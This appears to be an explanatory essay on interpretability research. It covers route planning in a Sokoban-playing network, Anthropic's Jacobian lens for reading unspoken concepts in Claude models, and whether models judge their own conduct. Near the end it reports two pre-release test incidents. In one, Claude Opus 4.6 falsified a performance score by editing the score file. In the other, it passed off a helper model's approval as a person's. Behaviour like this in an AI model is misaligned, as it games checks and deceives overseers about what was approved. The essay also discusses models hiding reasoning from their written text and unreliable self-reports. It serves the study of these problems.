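Researchers built 25 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and 25 in which the player could push a box along a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each kind. The network normally chose the shorter option. The researchers then altered its internal representations, marking the squares of the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route with the direction that followed it. They counted the intervention as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route.

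| Layer changed | Player takes the long path | Same, with random vectors | Box takes the long route | Same, with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples they show, the researchers wrote only the first step of the long route into the network, but could then use the probes to decode a complete plan along that route. The network had apparently filled in the rest.

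Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a separately trained network. (The two groups share one author.) They changed single steps of the plan in difficult standard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. For the player's own path, the corresponding figures were 7.1 and 20.7 per cent.

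These rates are lower partly because the network can revise its plans. It tended not to follow a change that would leave a box stuck against a wall. When the researchers stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. By contrast, Bush and colleagues had blocked the whole short route and renewed the block at every step.

### What the network does with more time

Another set of levels from Bush and colleagues shows why extra time helps. In each, a corridor has one entrance, with a target on the entrance square and a box beside it. A second box and target are at the far end. The obvious first move is to push the near box onto the near target, but this seals the corridor, which makes the level unsolvable.

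In the longest corridors, the network at first planned this move. While the researchers held it still, its planned path grew backward from the far end of the corridor. Once the path reached the entrance, the plan changed, and the network pushed the near box out of the way. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no extra steps for corridors two squares long, two extra steps for ten squares and three for fourteen. This is consistent with the plan growing by a few squares at each step.

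On standard medium-difficulty levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps raised the network's success rate by 4.7 percentage points. Of all these levels, 6.9 per cent changed from failed to solved, while 2.2 per cent changed from solved to failed. In the newly solved levels, the network had been pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

The network also gains time to plan without help from researchers. It sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. Each step reduces its reward, so pacing would be wasteful unless the network gained something from it. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 loops, most of which began within the first five steps of a level.

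Several results suggest that the network uses this time to improve its plan. On hard levels, the probe's score for the plan was 51 per cent at the start of a loop, compared with 68 per cent at the same point in play without a loop. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 outside them. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of waiting steps, the network then made the same moves as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still, and these versions replaced much of their pacing with standing still.

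The network may not represent that it is pacing, even though pacing looks like a person stopping to think. A probe for whether the network was in a loop scored only 31 per cent, against 13 per cent for always answering yes. The network could be walking about until some route becomes strong enough to trigger a push.

### How the network extends a route and drops it

In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the same group (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) worked out much of the algorithm from the network's weights. They could read the plan directly from the network's channels, without a probe. Each of the three layers holds 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board, so there are 96 channels in total. The researchers labelled 59 of them as path channels. In one, a high value at a square means that a box there will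 move right.

When researchers erased at each step what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels, by 41.3 per cent. The plan is therefore mostly in the path channels. Some hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others, the long-term channels, hold moves ten to fifty steps ahead. If two boxes have to cross the same square at different times, the network can keep the later move in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over.

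Routes grow because the weights between channels copy activation from one square to the next. For a route that runs to the right, with $p(x)$ as the activation at square $x$, a simplified version is

$$p(x+1) \leftarrow p(x+1) + w\,p(x), \qquad p(x-1) \leftarrow p(x-1) + w\,p(x).$$

One rule extends a route forward from a box, and another extends one backward from a target. Weaker weights pass activation to the channel for another direction, which lets a route turn, but because they are weaker, routes tend to run straight until something stops them.

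Walls put negative values into the path channels. The rules above multiply whatever value they find, so the weights that spread a positive value along a route will also spread a negative one. The researchers followed this through a level in which the first route was a dead end:

1. Routes begin to grow forward from the box and backward from the target.
2. The route from the target reaches a junction, where it could go straight on or turn. The weights for going straight are stronger, so it goes straight on.
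3. It meets a wall, turns, and meets a second wall.
4. The second wall puts a strong negative value at the end of the route. This value spreads back along the route towards the junction.
5. At the junction, the channel for going straight weakens. The channel for turning, which the stronger one had been suppressing, becomes active.
6. The new branch grows until it joins the route from the box.

To test this account, the researchers made the negative values near the second wall positive. The network then kept the blocked route and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated the intervention in 512 levels, at points where a negative value next to a planned square had preceded a sharp drop in that square's activation. The intervention prevented the drop in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term channels, probably because negative values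 have other uses in the short-term channels.

### What decides between two routes

Routes can also compete when neither is blocked. If two routes leave a box in different directions, the short-term channels for those directions suppress each other at the box's square. In a level with two equally good routes, both started with similar activations, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. Removing the weights responsible for this suppression left both routes active.

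This is closer to a comparison than anything the experiments on rhyme or on Leela established, because the network represents two candidate routes at once and their relative strengths determine which one it follows. But a route's strength is a property of its own activations, just as "rabbit" may just have been more active than "habit" in Haiku. The strength is an evaluation only if it tracks how good the route is.

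Targets strengthen a route and walls weaken it, so a route's strength reflects whether the box can get through. Taufeeque and colleagues liken this strength to a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates the future reward from a position or move. The comparison holds only partly, because the training reward included a penalty for every step, so shorter routes earned more reward, but a route's strength doesn't reflect its length.

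The network usually takes the shorter route because it needs fewer updates to complete. To separate the effect of a route's length from how soon it is completed, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was two squares short, it chose the shorter one. This suggests that the network roughly chooses whichever route connects first.

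In 2024, the group had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. A probe applied to the whole board could read the network's estimate of its total future reward almost perfectly, but the researchers found no separate values for separate plans. The later results are compatible with that finding, because the routes compete square by square and no complete plan needs its own score. If a route's strength counts as an evaluation, this competition is a rough kind of search.

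The comparison can also go wrong. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, for no reason the researchers could find. In one level, the network kept revising its plan without getting any closer to a solution. It put a box on a target, replaced it with a second box, and kept swapping the two.

The researchers found the same main components in four more networks of this design, so the mechanism is not peculiar to one training run. Other designs may work differently. In 2024, the group also probed a network that keeps no internal state between moves. They could read a plan from it too, with an F1 score of 84.5 per cent, but the network computed the plan afresh at every move, and the plan did not improve with time.

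None of the mechanisms in these studies assesses the aim of getting boxes onto targets. Training set that aim through the reward, and the network judges routes by whether they serve it. Bush and colleagues removed the player from some levels, so that nothing could ever move a box, and the network still planned routes from the boxes to the targets. (In some of these levels the plan later faded, which they could not explain.)

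The mismatch over route length has a simpler explanation than the network setting its own standard. Completing a route quickly is nearly always as good as measuring its length, so training put little pressure on the network to measure it. Taufeeque and colleagues do describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning, possibly a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, so they may have missed something, but the network would have earned no extra reward for questioning whether the boxes belonged on the targets.

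## How Claude models reason with unspoken concepts

Researchers could read a Sokoban agent's plan square by square because the network's layout matches the board. Language models have no such layout, but in July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a method called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists the words that a Claude model is poised to say at each point in a text, whether or not it goes on to say them. With it, the team found steps of reasoning that the models never wrote down, and could often change an answer by changing one of those steps.

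Anthropic also invited outside researchers to respond and published their separate essays together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One essay includes an attempt to repeat the findings on an open model.

### The Jacobian lens

The method starts from a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the model's final activations, both at $t$ and at every later token $t'$. A Jacobian is a table of numbers giving the size of each shift per unit of change. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over the positions in a thousand ordinary texts:

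$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and treat the result as if it came from the last layer:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and $W_U$ is the model's unembedding matrix, which scores every token. The result is a ranked list of words. A word ranks high if activations like these, on average over many texts, make the model more likely to output it, immediately or later.

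Averaging over many texts mostly removes effects that are specific to one prompt. In a question about legs, activations that represent a spider make the model more likely to say "8". They don't do this in most other texts, so the effect nearly vanishes from the average, while their general tendency to make the model say "spider" remains.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the activations. There are more of these directions than an activation has dimensions, so combining enough of them could produce almost any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as only what a few directions can produce together, usually 25 at most. It accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

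The team numbers each model's layers from 0 to 100. The silent reasoning shows up between about layers 38 and 92. Below that range the lists are mostly noise, and above it they mainly give the next token.

### Changing one step of the reasoning

To test whether a model uses the concepts on these lists, the researchers exchanged one for another. They put the direction for the original word and the direction for its replacement side by side in a matrix $V$, and changed the activation $h$ as follows:

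$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + V\,(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{\dagger} h.$$

The two numbers in $c$ measure how much of each direction the activation contains. The pseudoinverse of $V$, written $V^{\dagger}$, extracts them, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If an activation contains a lot of "spider" and hardly any "ant", the swap reverses those amounts and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but researchers using the lens found it in the middle layers. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's top answer became "6".

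They repeated this with 50 two-hop questions, in which the model has to work out one unstated fact to reach another. Each time, they swapped in a random concept of the same kind, and they counted the swap as a success only if the model's first choice became the answer that fitted the new concept. Swaps succeeded in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

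The direction for "spider" might partly encode "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. To check, the researchers compared swapping the unstated concept with swapping the answer at different depths in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, which suggests that the model represented the concept before the answer.

Another test compared the J-space with the rest of the activations. For each unstated concept, the researchers built a representation without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They then split this representation into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder worked in 28 per cent, and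 in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's J-space content fixed. Most of the concept's representation therefore lies outside the J-space, but the small part inside has much more effect on the answer.

The same swap can also change the model's answers to several kinds of question. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the model named the yuan as the currency. The swap worked best on countries. Across countries, months, animals and number words, it succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the lens had found little of the original concept, and the swap worked least well on number words.

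In one example, Sonnet 4.5 completed a rhyming couplet. After "The soldier marched into the night", it wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens detected "fight" as the model began the line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in the model's internal state, its next word changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light".

"Fight" and "light" rhyme, like "night" and "light" in the Gemma models, so a stored sound alone cannot explain the change. But the changed word comes directly before the rhyme, so the example shows backward planning over a much shorter distance than the "green" and "rabbit" experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Morning" and "light" also often appear together, so ordinary association may explain part of the effect.

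### Several steps in one forward pass

Two-hop questions have one unstated step. To test a longer chain, the researchers gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which has two intermediate results, 21 and 42. The model correctly answered 49. None of the three numbers was in the J-space in the first third of the network. They then rose in the rankings together and separated around layer 71. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the answer.

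A model can also reason this way while writing about something else. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively later layers. The model still copied the sentence as usual. Such concepts almost never appeared without the instruction.

These results are good evidence that Claude models reason in steps without writing them down. But a sum has only one correct value at each stage, so the model had nothing to choose between.

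### Choosing whether to repeat or switch

One of the experiments does involve a choice. The prompt included a history of Sonnet 4.5's choices between A and B, ending with A, and a statement that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. The instructions were to consider whether to repeat that choice or switch, and to reply with a single character. The model chose A again in the "happy" version and B in the "sad" one.

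The researchers applied the lens at the prompt's final full stop. Words such as "repeat" and "continuation" ranked high in the "happy" version, while "switch" and "change" ranked high in the "sad" version. The prompt names both strategies, but only the one that suited the outcome was strongly present. If the J-space merely echoed the text, both should have appeared each time.

The researchers then swapped the two prompts' strategies in the J-space. The model now answered B in the "happy" version and A in the "sad" one, so the strategy words influence its choice.

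Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote one of the invited essays, finds this experiment particularly convincing. A full stop is an odd place to represent "switch" if the model is only predicting the next token. The model probably registers whether it is happy or sad, settles on a strategy, stores it at the full stop, and then works out which letter the strategy requires. A useful further check would be to use a history that ended in B, so that "switch" should lead to A. If it still led to B, the strategy words might simply be associated with the letters.

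The experiment shows that the model selected a strategy and used it, but not that it weighed the two strategies. A simple rule, "repeat if happy, switch if sad", would produce every one of these results, including the reversals. The prompt already states how the last choice turned out, so the model doesn't need to estimate what A or B is worth. Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-space content as the model's "strategy assessment", but they measured only the strategy that any assessment would have produced.

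A harder version could apply the test suggested earlier for rhymes. Suppose the history showed that A had paid out in six of ten tries and B in seven, in varying amounts. Researchers could look for an internal estimate of each option's value, gradually raise A's estimate, and see whether the strategy changed from "switch" to "repeat" when it passed B's.

The J-space may be a poor place to look for a comparison between strategies. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model an artificial blend of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]." In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, where the J-space starts to carry meaningful content, they jumped to one country or the other. If strategies behave the same way, the losing option will have mostly disappeared by the time the lens can read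 anything, and any weighing will have happened earlier or outside the J-space.

Rival candidates don't always disappear. When the model silently counted the 40 characters in a line, the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43 and "fifty". As with "rabbit" and "habit" in Haiku, the model represented several candidates at once, but the lens results don't show how it judged between them.

In another invited essay, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who work on AI consciousness and welfare, suggest that models might use the J-space to assess options against their goals, or even to reflect on those goals. They present this as a possibility for future research, and the repeat-or-switch experiment does not settle the question.

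### Tasks that use the J-space and tasks that bypass it

A concept can be in the J-space without the model using it for the task at hand. The researchers showed this with passages that never name their own language, written in Spanish and other languages. For the Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space and gave the model several tasks.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
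|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

The lens found the name of the language about equally often in all these kinds of task, and the results were similar across eight passages. But the model used the name only when it had to name the language or reason from it. The model evidently has another representation of Spanish, outside the J-space, that is enough for writing Spanish and for noticing a sentence that doesn't belong.

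In other cases, information enters the J-space for some tasks but not others. To continue a text with fixed line lengths, a model has to track how many characters are in the current line. While the model did this, the lens found no numbers, and an intervention meant to change a count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared, and the same intervention changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the intervention changed the answer from F to S.

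Gurnee and colleagues call the first kind of processing automatic and the second flexible. In flexible tasks, the model has to use a piece of information in whatever way the question requires. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space, so lens readings need the same caution as probes. "Spanish" was on the lists even when changing it had no effect.

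### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed the J-space's main contents by setting the ten most active word directions to zero at every token, across a band of layers. They left alone the directions for words the model was already likely to say next. With the widest of the three bands they tested, Sonnet 4.5 went from answering nearly all the two-hop questions correctly to almost none, while most of its predictions in ordinary text changed much less.

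The damage varied across fourteen tasks. Sonnet 4.5 was about as good as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, spotting the odd one out, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and finding answers in a passage. It did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5, whose J-space was intact, on analogies, summaries, translation, a simple cipher, trivia questions and sonnets.

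The researchers take this as support for the distinction between automatic and flexible processing. The pattern may also have arisen because sparing the likely next words protects only the next token, so the ablation may have removed words the model was preparing to write a little later. In nearly all the unaffected tasks, the model could pick its answer from options or text it was given, while in the affected ones it had to produce the answer itself. Performance fell on trivia questions, even though they require little reasoning, but not on multiple-choice questions.

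School mathematics problems allowed a more direct comparison, because the model could attempt the same problems with or without written working. Removing the J-space hurt its performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately.

When a model calculates without writing out its steps, it has to hold each intermediate result in its activations until it uses it, and it can't begin a step until the previous one is finished. In the sum above, the model could not compute 42 until it had 21, and it had almost run out of layers by the time it reached 49. Once the model writes "42", the number is part of the text, so the model can use it when computing every later token, and the next calculation starts again from the first layer.

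A model can therefore do some of the same reasoning steps either silently or in writing. The more steps it can do in one forward pass, the fewer it needs to write down, so Nanda expects that larger models will be able to keep more of their reasoning out of the text.

### What the lens can miss

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can only identify concepts whose name is a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. Barez and colleagues point out that if only "photo" appears, nobody can tell whether it stands for photographs or is the first part of a word such as "photoperiodism". Gurnee and colleagues think this explains some of the failed swaps, since the direction for a single token may not match the one the model uses.

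The lens's lists also don't show how the concepts relate to one another, and "spider", "legs" and "eight" could go together in several ways. This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for deliberation, because a model weighing two options must connect each one with its own advantages. A list containing "repeat", "switch", "good" and "risky" would not show which strategy was the risky one.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed the lens mathematically in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* and found that it mainly reflects what the model is likely to output soon, and that a few concepts dominate. If so, the lens is better suited to finding the next step in a line of reasoning than a distant goal. They also proposed a correction that recovers unstated concepts more reliably.

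*R-lens*, a follow-up on open models, suggests that much of the noise in the early layers came from the original lens rather than the model. The method changes how the calculation passes back through the layers so that fewer errors build up. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, it found "Japan" at layer 2, while the original lens found it only at layer 14. In nearly all the models tested, removing the directions it identified also harmed the answers more than removing those identified by the original lens. The advantage was greatest in the largest of them, although none was a Claude model. Silent reasoning may therefore begin earlier than the first results suggested.

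### Attempts to repeat the findings on an open model

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried the main experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Building the lens took only 25 short texts. They used it to find unstated concepts in several kinds of text, such as the English word behind an answer in another language, and swapping those concepts changed the answer. Swapping the item that the model was about to name had a weak effect in the expected direction.

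The results on reasoning and planning were less encouraging. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and Nanda thinks mistakes in the set-up or a weaker model could be the reason. In two-hop questions, swapping the unstated concept had an effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. A model that represents Paris as roughly "France" plus "capital city" needs no separate step to connect Paris and France. The spider experiment had to rule out a similar objection. The comparison of depths makes this explanation unlikely for Sonnet 4.5, but the Qwen results do not rule it out for Qwen.

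The same group also found that when Qwen read an ambiguous sentence, single tokens for Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean" often appeared in the J-space. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally recognised the pun. When the researchers steered it away from these phrases, it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast.

This work is preliminary and covers a few prompts, and the sample replies are hand-picked. But the phrases describe something for the model to do, whereas "spider" and "42" are facts it has worked out. If the result holds up, a model can represent the need to interpret something before it has an interpretation.

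### The comparison with a workspace in the brain

Gurnee and colleagues modelled many of their experiments on global workspace theory, which describes the brain as specialised systems that work in parallel without awareness. In this theory, a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all these systems can read. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory's neural version, wrote the first of the invited essays. They exchanged drafts with the Anthropic team, which ran several experiments at their suggestion.

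Dehaene and Naccache consider the J-space a real analogue of the workspace. A model can report what is in it and use it for many different purposes, it holds a limited amount, and routine processing goes on without it. They point out several differences too:

- The brain's workspace keeps information active through loops between regions, while a forward pass goes through the layers only once.
- The J-space holds about 25 active words at a time, compared with three or four items in human working memory, although many of the words overlap in meaning. With unrelated words, the real capacity seems to be about six.
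- Claude has no body and no lasting memory of past events, so any sense of self is probably very different from a person's.

One experiment tested whether the model needs the J-space to hold back an obvious answer. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it. In one version of the task it then had to name the country, and in the other it had to name any country except that one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name the country. But when the task was to avoid France, the model named it about five times as often as before, which suggests that it needs to represent the forbidden answer in order to avoid it.

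Butlin and colleagues are more cautious about the word "workspace". They accept that some representations are unusually easy for a model to report and reason with, but they are not yet convinced that these representations form a single system. The lens selects directions by their influence on later output, so it would tend to find influential representations even if each worked through a separate mechanism.

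Dehaene and Naccache also describe the J-space as a "covert deliberation space". In their theory, this mainly means that information is available for flexible reasoning, which the swap experiments support. The system doesn't have to compare options by their worth. The theory's second requirement, self-monitoring, comes closer to such a comparison because it includes detecting errors and judging how likely the system's own states are to lead to a goal. Dehaene and Naccache consider the evidence for self-monitoring in Claude preliminary, and propose testing whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge.

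## Whether models assess their own conduct without saying so

A model can plan a rhyme or a route without assessing its aim or its own behaviour. A few experiments on Claude models come closer to showing such assessment. In these, words such as "BUT", "damn" and "honestly" appear in the J-space, the set of words a model is poised to say, in situations where a person might be judging what they had just done.

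There are at least three ways to read such a word:

- A conflict detector registers a mismatch, for instance between the answer in the text and the answer the model had been about to give. It needs no view about which is better.
- A learned association links a kind of situation with certain words. If training has often paired accounts of cheating with words such as "honest", those words may become active whenever a text resembles such an account.
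- An assessment that governs action applies a standard to what the model is doing, and the model then acts differently depending on the result.

An association can change what a model writes, so an effect on behaviour is not enough to establish that the model has made an assessment. An assessment should also depend on the merits of the case, so that the model acts differently in two situations that look alike but differ in what is right.

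### An objection that the model does not voice

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose options it did not favour. They gave it pairs of outcomes on which reasonable people disagree, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and recorded which it preferred. Where it had a clear preference, they prefilled its reply, meaning they wrote the opening themselves, so that it began with the other option.

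Immediately after the words "Option A" or "Option B", the token "BUT", in capitals, was strongly present in the J-space. The researchers compared this with three other prefills:

- the option that the model preferred
- an obviously wrong preference for somebody else, such as a cost-of-living campaigner who chooses to raise food prices
- a factual error, such as the wrong capital city

"BUT" was much weaker in all three, and also in the base model (Sonnet 4.5 before the post-training that turned it into an assistant) when that model read the same disfavoured choices. Words such as "false", "despite" and "although" were less specific, since in both models they also followed the factual errors and the campaigner's odd choice.

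Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever acted on the objection. In 88 per cent of cases it went on to argue for the option the researchers had picked for it, and in 11 per cent it ended its reply there. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. After the factual errors and the campaigner's choice, it corrected itself or stopped nearly every time, and argued for the wrong answer in only 3 per cent of cases. The model could therefore abandon a prefill, but didn't do so for the sake of its own preferences.

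A conflict detector explains part of this. The model may have settled on an option while processing the question, and "BUT" may register that the text now contains the other one. However, the model had presumably also represented the right capital city, and the wrong one produced much less "BUT". A learned association might explain the difference. An assistant that favours animal welfare has probably learned to add a reservation when it mentions cheap food, whereas it has learned to call a wrong capital false. The base model has not had that training.

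An assessment that governs action fits the results least well. The 11 per cent of cases in which the model stopped leave some room for one, because the model also sometimes stopped in response to plain errors. It would help to know how often the model stops after its preferred option. The experiment also measured "BUT" without changing it, so it would help to know whether the model stops less often when researchers remove the word. Gurnee and colleagues describe "BUT" as an internal objection that the model doesn't voice. That may be right, but an objection with no known effect is hard to distinguish from a by-product.

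The post-trained model also seems to register when it is playing a part. When researchers told it to play one of 40 characters, including a demon and a poet, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the J-space at the start of its turn. Neither word did so in the base model, or when the instructions said that the assistant was Claude. The word "disclaimer" appeared nowhere in the transcripts, so the model was not just echoing the text. But it can register that it is playing a part without judging that anything is wrong with its reply.

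Words that sound more like a verdict have appeared while a model was misbehaving. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. "Manipulation" appeared in the J-space as it typed the false values. In another case, it got a helper model it was directing to approve an action, then used that approval as if a person had given it. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared as it composed the message. Claude continued both times. These words may describe the task more than they express disapproval of it. A forger has to keep in mind that a document is fake to make it look real, and "realistic" also appeared when the model decided to edit the scores.

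### What a model knows about its own answers

Asking a model whether it has assessed what it did is unreliable, because it can give a fluent account of a process that did not take place. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95.

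When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They made a second attribution graph for this longer prompt and found the same features as before, so they saw no sign that the model had switched to the carrying method taught in school.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusts its weights toward any method that gives correct sums, while its explanations imitate the ones people write. The explanation is a fairly pure case of learned association, in which a question about a sum calls up the textbook method. This one example shows that a self-report needs independent support, though not that every self-report is produced this way.

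In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether a model consults its own earlier activations when it decides whether it meant to say something. The model reads a sentence, such as one about a painting that hangs crookedly, and is asked what word comes to mind. The experimenter prefills an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asks whether the model meant to say it or said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 normally says that it was an accident.

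The model could conclude that it hadn't meant "bread" by rereading the sentence and noticing that it has nothing to do with bread, or by checking the activations from just before the reply, which contain its prediction of what it was going to say. To separate the two, Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the activations on the sentence. This left the text unchanged but made the model's earlier state fit the word forced into its reply. Opus 4.1 then became more likely to say that it had meant "bread", and it made up a reason for having thought of it. In one case it found its own reason so odd that it took the claim back.

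Adding the concept of the forced word had a larger effect than adding an unrelated concept. When Lindsey added "bread" only after the forced word, while the model was reading the question about it, there was no similar effect. The test covered 50 pairs of sentences and words, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the effect most strongly of the Claude models tested.

This is good evidence that the model's answer depends partly on what it represented before the forced word, and not only on the text. Lindsey suggests that a fairly simple mechanism could be responsible, in which an attention head compares the word in the reply with the word the model had predicted. This mechanism could detect that "bread" was not the model's own choice, but not whether it was a good answer. The invented reasons, like the carried 1, seem to be what people usually say when asked to explain themselves.

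Models also react to such mismatches when nobody asks about them. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that post-trained models largely settle on a topic before they write the first word of a reply to an open-ended prompt. If researchers prefilled a reply on a different topic, the models became less certain about the words that followed. The measure of uncertainty was entropy,

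$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v ,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$. Entropy was three to four times lower when a model continued its own text than when it continued someone else's. Part of the effect came from an internal representation of how surprising the latest token was, given what the model had predicted.

A mismatch can therefore change what a model does next without any judgement of what it has done. When asked, the models could report whether someone had prefilled their reply, but they did so through a different mechanism from the one behind their unspoken reaction to a forced answer, and it became active only just before the report. This is a reason for caution about "BUT", since a model that can report a conflict when asked may not be using the representation that the lens picked up.

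Researchers disagree about whether any of this is self-monitoring. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compares language models with computer programs. An ordinary program uses values in memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. Every language model uses its activations, but to monitor itself it would have to represent something about them, for example that it had guessed an answer.

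Singh and colleagues examined a related experiment by Lindsey, in which the model is told that someone may have injected a thought into its activations and is asked whether it detects one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude this way, so they used four open models and added a third kind of trial, in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish an injection from the effect of the prompt. They seemed to detect that something was unusual, but not that someone had tampered with their activations.

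Other studies of injected thoughts have found similar results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can notice that something is wrong even when they cannot reliably tell what it is. Detection also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model that had read an explanation of how it might detect earlier injections identified them in 39.9 per cent of cases, with a false alarm rate of 0.8 per cent. Without such an explanation, the injection had a negligible effect on its answers. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models detect injections best when they speak in the assistant role they learned in post-training. This matches the result for "BUT", which was also much stronger after post-training.

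### Failing not to think of something

In the forced-word test, the model could react to an odd word in the text. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a reaction to something that existed only in the activations. They told a model to copy a fixed sentence without thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge. It copied the sentence perfectly, but "bridge" and "damn" appeared in its J-space as it did so. In the base model, "Golden" appeared alongside only general words such as "thinking".

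They repeated this with 40 concepts, 30 of them famous names and 10 of them common nouns, and compared it with an instruction to think about the concept. The concept itself showed up in nearly every trial, whatever the instruction and whichever the model. Words beginning with "fail", and the word "damn", never appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. When the instruction was not to, they appeared as follows:

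| Word in the J-space | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| A word beginning with "fail" | 17% of trials | 93% of trials |
| "Damn" | 30% of trials | 82% of trials |

Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a trace of metacognition, meaning that the model appraises its own thinking. They call this interpretation more speculative than their readings of "BUT" and "disclaimer" because they have not shown that the failure causes the words. The instruction alone might cause them.

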